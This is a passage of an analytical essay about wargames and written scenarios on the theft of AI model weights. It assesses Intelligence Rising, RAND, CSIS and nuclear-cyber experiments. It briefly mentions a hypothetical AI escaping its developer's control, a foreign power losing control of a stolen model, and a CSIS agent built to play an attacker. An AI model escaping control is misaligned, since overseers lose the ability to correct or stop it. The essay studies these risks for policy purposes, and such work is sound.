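A theft would create a similar problem, because pressuring the original developer wouldn't bring back the copy. But a thief usually has good reason to keep a stolen model private. The government might still be able to bargain with one foreign state, whereas it could hardly negotiate with everyone who had downloaded an open model. It would lose that advantage if the thief published the weights.

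The officials' other difficulties would probably also arise after a theft, though this is again an inference. A company that had lost its weights might play down the model's capabilities or its own security failures, and a government that had funded the company might be inclined to believe it. If officials struggled to agree on when a wave of cyberattacks became a crisis, they might find it even harder to agree when a model had been quietly copied and no one had yet been harmed.

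The officials also considered whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. That decision would be especially awkward after a theft. Warning China about a dangerous stolen model makes sense if criminals have it, but if China stole it, the warning would reveal what the United States knows.

Espionage had a smaller part in an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members of two US House committees on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a custom AI agent played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. Login credentials were one of ten kinds of target, but the agent concentrated on ports and logistics software. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* adds that some intrusions seemed intended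 to preserve access for later use. The lawmakers were therefore dealing with spying as preparation for sabotage, and stealing an AI model wasn't among the options. The agent chose its targets, but CSIS had built it to attack, so the fact that it attacked isn't evidence about Beijing.

### A theft on paper

RAND's other published scenarios don't open with a stolen model either. In *Infinite Potential*, another report in the same series, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) cover six runs of Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims it already has AGI and asks Washington for support. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten runs of Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. In that scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and states and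 other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants wanted more counterintelligence, among other things, but they weren't responding to stolen weights.

RAND may have run a relevant exercise that it hasn't published. Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote in a post about the first of these reports that the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, but the three reports together cover only 20 runs. The AI Futures Project's exercise opens with stolen weights, but the published accounts don't explain how officials responded.

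The best substitute is a written scenario that nobody played. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical American company whose model, by preliminary estimates, speeds up AI research tenfold. The company plans to pause development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. It has invested heavily in security, limited access to the weights and set up a programme to detect insider threats, but these measures aren't enough to stop a state. US intelligence has seen signs that foreign governments know about the model and may be planning to steal it.

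A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to develop more powerful ones. Wasil and colleagues see at least two ways this could end in catastrophe. The foreign power could lose control of the AI because it lacks proper safeguards, or it could develop those safeguards, keep control and use the AI for military and cyber attacks on other countries.

Wasil and colleagues think the government would have few options after the theft. It couldn't "unrelease" the weights and might need an agreement with everyone who had them. They therefore concentrate on prevention. They give no plan for the first 48 hours after the theft, though they do for an AI that is escaping its developer's control. That plan includes halting development, securing the weights, and bringing together AI and national security experts.

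Attribution matters even before the weights are stolen. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the government could negotiate with the suspected attacker or pre-emptively disrupt its cyber operations, and both options require a suspect. The government could also lock down the data centre that holds the weights, which would make sense whoever was planning the theft.

The government would still have decisions to make the day after, perhaps starting with whether the American company should continue its pause. If the thief could match the tenfold speed-up, it could make as much progress during a three-month pause as in 30 months of research at the old pace. If the company resumed work, it would be developing a model it had just judged too dangerous to continue.

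The thief would probably need a lot of computing power to achieve that speed-up. Wasil and colleagues suggest in their loss-of-control scenario that the United States might limit China's access to computing power and research if the two countries can't reach an agreement. The same measure could slow a Chinese thief, so the government may have more options after a theft than the paper implies. But restricting chips could also make China less willing to agree to shut down its copy. Players in Intelligence Rising have both escalated and negotiated after thefts, and a written scenario can't show which course officials would choose.

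## What lessons have been drawn, and how well supported are they?

The best-supported lesson from these games is that AI developers should secure their research well before they expect anyone to steal it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also conclude that a theft could trigger a war and that AI companies need rigorous audits, but their games provide weaker evidence for both. How far any of these lessons can be trusted depends on whether the players, mostly people interested in AI in games run by the designers themselves, acted as real governments and companies would.

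### Secure systems early

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that late thefts frequently "blindsided" players who hadn't protected their systems. Three facilitators agree on this after many sessions. It also fits research cited in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), where experiments and content analysis found that people tend to overestimate cyber capabilities and underestimate cyber vulnerabilities. A player who thinks this way would expect to hack rivals successfully and give little thought to being hacked.

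The players' surprise doesn't prove that earlier spending on security would have saved them. To find out, the facilitators would have to compare teams that built up their defences early with teams that didn't, and they report no such comparison.

It also depends on which thefts matter most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival attempts a theft in each of five rounds, and each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding against a careless team and a 15% chance against a well-defended one.

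| When the team improves its security | Chance of at least one theft in five rounds | Chance of a theft in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 56% | 15% |
| Before the fourth round | 75% | 15% |
| Never | 83% | 30% |

Early security prevents more thefts over the whole game, but the team that waits until the fourth round is just as safe in the last round, when the facilitators think a theft is most dangerous. The best argument for starting early is that a team may not be able to catch up later, because cyber power takes several rounds to accumulate. A real company would probably also struggle to rebuild its security quickly.

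The facilitators worry that the world will take security seriously too late. Writing in 2024, they said that no powerful cyberattack had yet caused a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. They argue that if that moment comes late in an AI race, the victim is unlikely to have a chance to catch up. They compare this to Nazi Germany capturing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two centres of the American atomic bomb project, in 1944. That was impossible, but stealing AI research doesn't require an army, and they consider an equivalent loss plausible and arguably likely.

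The remark does not account for attacks since 2024. The analogy is also imperfect. Everyone knew about Sputnik, but someone who stole model weights would have every reason to keep the theft secret, so it might shock nobody.

Surprisingly, given these warnings, neither the preprint nor the journal version gives specific advice on securing weights or algorithmic secrets. Both advise decision-makers to expect rapid change, coordinate on safety, and combine binding agreements with technical verification. They also recommend that governments prepare legal options for nationalising AI companies and consider strict regulation before scientists agree that it is necessary. The recommendation closest to security advice is that policy advisers treat the algorithms and hardware behind AI progress as comparable in importance to national security.

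Gruetzemacher had similar priorities when he spoke to Axios in 2025. He wanted the Trump administration to see that responsible AI development requires some coordination on algorithms, and he called this a national security concern.

Leaving out technical security advice is defensible, because a game that decides the outcome of a hack with a few dice rolls can show that players neglect security but not which defences work. For guidance on defences, the facilitators cite a separate report on securing model weights.

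### Theft as a trigger for war

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call poor security one of the most likely triggers of war late in an AI race, except in a world where countries develop safe RTAI together, in a scientific project like the Large Hadron Collider or the International Space Station. Presumably countries would have less reason to steal a system that everyone was already building.

The warning is about real AI races, and the facilitators don't report how many wars in their games followed a theft. They say running the game has made them significantly more worried about a military conflict over AI, but they attribute this mainly to players who attack because a rival is about to deploy RTAI, a motive that doesn't require a theft.

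Research on cyber operations gives some reason for doubt. Schneider and colleagues describe a growing literature of case studies, experiments and wargames that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. In some cases, they may encourage restraint. But these findings may not apply to the theft of an AI system that could let one country dominate the others, because such a system is very different from most things hackers steal.

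The end of a game may also make war more attractive than it would be in reality. Players who order a missile strike in the last ten minutes don't have to live with the consequences, as real leaders would expect to, and they may want an exciting finish. Many real leaders would also have more time to decide.

The facilitators have identified a danger that governments should plan for, because even a small chance of nuclear war is worth reducing. But the games provide little evidence about whether spending money on preventing theft would reduce the risk more than spending it on, say, a crisis hotline.

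### Audits and verified agreements

Players deceive one another so often that Gruetzemacher and colleagues see a case for rigorous audits of companies pursuing radically transformative AI. They also favour regulations requiring AI companies to disclose more, even if only to government officials. They say governments should have enough technical staff to form their own view instead of relying on company lobbyists. The facilitators think the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and eventually signing treaties with robust verification.

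The games provide much better evidence that teams deceive each other and break agreements than that audits can stop them. Players were duplicitous in most games. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop RTAI, and usually at least one team with significant research resources broke it. Players rarely made audits a priority, so the facilitators had few opportunities to see whether audits worked. They base their optimism that humanity will manage to coordinate on "a handful of games".

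The rules also build in the assumption that verification helps, because the optional defection check makes cheating harder when negotiators put more effort into verification. The game can therefore show whether players choose to negotiate inspections, but not whether inspections would work.

The evidence on pauses has a similar weakness. The facilitators say that stopping before the final level of AI frequently led to better outcomes because it gave players time to verify safety, though they add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. The rules and the facilitator determined how much safer a pause made the AI, so the better outcomes mostly reflect what the designers believe about pauses. The designers may well be right, but the games give a reader who disagrees no reason to change their mind.

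Audits could also make theft easier. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that verifying the safeguards in a rival's AI would require unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive national security technology. Spies could bribe any inspector with access to a model, and some inspectors might work for a rival government. A workable agreement would need to let inspectors check a few specific facts, such as whether a company was training a large model, without letting them copy the weights or learn the company's methods.

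### Lessons from the AI Safety Camp game

The player who won the AI Safety Camp session as China concluded that covert, opportunistic actors can get the upper hand over those who are open about their good intentions. Such actors find easy ways to show goodwill while hiding some of what they intend. After losing, the Alphabet player thought the company should have researched human-level decision-making in secret, or at least won some support before announcing it.

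One session is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially because the China player went in hoping to teach people in AI safety to be careful about cooperating with ruthless actors. The same strategy might have failed against more suspicious and experienced opponents.

Most of the 43 games involved deception, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say whether deceptive teams won more often than honest ones. They say that deception can make agreements break down, and that good outcomes almost always require coordination. Covert action may therefore help a team beat its rivals while making the result worse for everyone else.

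The game also suggests that AI agreements should cover hacking. The Singapore Agreement had no clause against it. Such a clause would have let other countries accuse China of breaking its word, which would have been useful because China justified its attack by citing Alphabet's violation of the same agreement. The Americans would have given up nothing by including one.

But a clause wouldn't necessarily have stopped China's build-up. In the game, China gave up some cyber power to monitor Tencent and win American support, but it still went on to seek a decisive lead. An effective ban would need a way to detect violations, which is difficult when a team can build up its hacking ability in secret. The more practical lesson may be that teams should check the final draft of an agreement before signing it.

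### How much do the facilitators and players shape the results?

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design Intelligence Rising, decided whether actions succeeded, and then interpreted what happened. They acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their professional networks.

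Their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems, and the article's summary of their experience lists no work in intelligence or computer security. This matters more for espionage than for most other parts of the game because the facilitator has to judge how plausible a break-in is and whether the victim would notice. Someone who had investigated real break-ins might set quite different odds.

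Because the three regularly compared notes, their agreement about theft shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. If one decided early that weights were easy to steal, the others could have adopted the same assumption, and all three could then have seen many successful thefts.

In the early games, Avin and colleagues used the debrief as a check on the facilitator's biases by having players record any disagreements with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. This can catch a ruling that the players find implausible, but not a mistaken assumption that everyone in the room shares.

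The players probably shared assumptions, because the facilitators found many of them by word of mouth among people interested in AI strategy and risk. They also tended to be younger, better educated and wealthier than average, and to live in Europe or North America. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this could reflect players' personal views, or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Players who already worry about advanced AI may be quicker than a typical executive or minister to treat a stolen model as a catastrophe.

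The portrayal of China is another weak point. The facilitators found that even American players weren't good at switching quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, and they probably find Chinese leaders harder still to portray. Yet the Chinese government is the thief in several of the facilitators' main examples. A reader could easily conclude that China is especially likely to steal AI, when the games are largely evidence of what Western players expect of China.

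The facilitators' main reply is that almost every game included people with relevant expertise, which they say made the actions and stories more realistic. That is a good reason to take the players' ideas about AI companies seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their ideas about espionage, since someone can know a lot about training models without knowing how an intelligence agency chooses its targets.

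The game's designers can also point to its technology tree, which they designed by 2020 and which was a surprisingly reasonable approximation of AI progress up to 2024. But this was partly luck, because they had deliberately made progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality. The tree's accuracy is also not evidence either way on whether they judged hacking correctly.

### Can role-play predict real decisions?

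The forecasting research that Avin and colleagues cite in favour of role-play is a stronger reply. Their source is an encyclopedia entry by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, but the evidence comes from experiments by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, some of them with his colleague J. Scott Armstrong.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, a dispute over revenue between the owners and players of American football teams, and an investment decision at British Steel. Some participants read a description and used their own judgement to predict the decision. Green also asked 21 game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, to predict the decisions. Another 933 people took the roles of those involved and interacted, producing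 158 forecasts. A forecast was correct if it matched what had happened.

Green (2004) got similar results with eight conflicts in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested whether people could forecast as well by imagining themselves in each party's position. They couldn't, and their forecasts were little better than guessing, which would have been right 28% of the time.

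| Study | Conflicts | Correct forecasts from interacting role-players | Correct forecasts from people who didn't interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green's first study | 6 | 64% | 28% with unaided judgement; 37% for game theorists |
| Green's follow-up | 8 | 62% | 32% with unaided judgement; 31% for game theorists |
| Green and Armstrong | 9 | 60% | 33% for students imagining the roles; 31% for naval postgraduates doing the same |

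The naval postgraduates counted as experts but did no better than second-year students, and the role-players who reached 60% were also novices. In these experiments, interacting with other people seems to have mattered more than knowing the subject. This is encouraging for Intelligence Rising, because players might not need a career in espionage to act as a government would. But it also weakens the facilitators' argument that their players' expertise makes the game realistic.

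The three studies provide less independent support than the table suggests. Five of the eight conflicts in the follow-up came from earlier research, so some similarity in the percentages is to be expected. In a commentary on the first study, *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) argued that its design had favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. But Armstrong had used at least three of the six conflicts in his own earlier research and later published with Green, so his commentary isn't an outside check.

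The bigger problem is that all of these conflicts had already happened, so informed observers could describe the situation. The conflicts also involved few decision-makers. Nobody can describe a race to RTAI as reliably, because nobody knows what the technology will be able to do or how well governments will understand it. Green cites Armstrong's principle that more realistic simulations should produce more accurate forecasts. By that standard, an AI game's accuracy depends on how realistic its technology and politics are, and nobody can check that.

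Avin and colleagues argue for using role-play anyway. They cite Armstrong's view that it suits situations with large changes and conflict between decision-makers, and add that forecasters can extrapolate from the past only when they expect small changes. This is a good reason to prefer role-play to extrapolation for an AI race, but it doesn't show that role-play is accurate in such cases.

A game also combines many decisions. If role-players have a 60% chance of predicting each decision correctly, and the chances are independent, a story that depends on five decisions in a row is entirely right only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). That is far better than the 0.2% expected from guessing, but still a poor basis for a plan. The games are therefore more believable on a single question, such as whether a government that is behind would try to steal, than on a long story in which the theft leads to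 a failed negotiation and then a war.

Games can be useful without predicting anything. Avin and colleagues value unlikely stories because such stories can reveal important events that ordinary forecasting would miss. Green's first study did not examine whether role-play helps people come up with strategic ideas. His follow-up assessed the forecasts' usefulness as well as their accuracy, and role-play again did best. A company that had never considered that an employee might be bribed could learn something from a game in which one sold its research, even if the rest of the story was absurd.

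### A wargame designed as an experiment

Gruetzemacher and colleagues refer to a type of policy game that compares how people decide under different conditions. Their own game is closer to a teaching exercise, so it wasn't meant to make such comparisons. Schneider and colleagues designed a wargame that does, and recruited 580 players in 115 teams to test whether the ability to hack nuclear command systems makes nuclear war more likely.

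Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which disputed a territory called the "Gray Region" with an evenly matched "Other State". The teams faced a low-intensity crisis and a higher-intensity one. The countries were fictional, so players did not have to guess how a Chinese president would behave.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. An exploit let the team hack the other country's nuclear command system, while a vulnerability was a weakness in the team's own system.

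| | Vulnerability in own system | No vulnerability in own system |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit against the other country | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| No exploit | Condition 3 | Condition 4, the control group |

They then looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, gave lower-level commanders authority to launch them, or automated the launch. They also recorded whether teams attacked the other country's nuclear forces (a counterforce campaign). Written plans, facilitators' notes and transcripts helped explain the teams' choices.

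Schneider and colleagues found that vulnerable countries had no immediate incentive to strike first, although many scholars had expected them to panic and do so. The greater danger came from teams with an exploit, which became overconfident and launched more aggressive counterforce campaigns. Vulnerable teams delegated or automated the decision to launch, which makes accidental nuclear war more likely.

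Random assignment is the main advantage of this design. In Intelligence Rising, a team with a lot of cyber power has often chosen to build it up. If that team later attacks, the cause could be the cyber power or the aggressive players who wanted it. Schneider and colleagues gave exploits to teams at random, so aggressive players should be about equally common on teams with and without an exploit.

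The design also makes good use of a limited number of teams. If the 115 teams were divided evenly, each condition would have about 29. But half of all teams would have an exploit, so the researchers could compare about 58 teams that had one with about 57 that didn't. If 50% of the first group and 30% of the second launched a counterforce campaign, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 18 points, so the difference would probably not be due to chance. With only 29 teams on each side, the margin would be about 25 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

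If AI theft works like the exploit in this experiment, the thief may be a greater danger than the victim, because a government that can read its rival's research might become overconfident and take risks it would otherwise avoid. The Intelligence Rising facilitators largely overlook this possibility and concentrate on victims who failed to secure their systems. The comparison with the experiment is only an analogy, since stealing a model is different from disabling a nuclear command system.

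The players were also more varied than those of Intelligence Rising. According to the Hoover Institution, where Schneider is a fellow, she ran about a hundred games in the project's first two years, with participants from around the world, including business and technology executives. But players still knew that no one would die, and random assignment can't correct for that.

Dividing teams into those with and without a vulnerability is also a simplification, because it leaves out how their networks are structured. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled ones make unintended escalation more likely. An AI version might need to distinguish a company that keeps its weights in one heavily guarded data centre from one that spreads copies across many.

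Even well-designed experiments may give different answers depending on the method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* reports on a survey experiment and an experimental wargame called SIGNAL, both of which examined nuclear weapons with tailored effects. The presence of these weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Similarly, a survey that asked officials how they would respond to a stolen AI model could produce more alarming answers than a game in which they had to deal with the other side.
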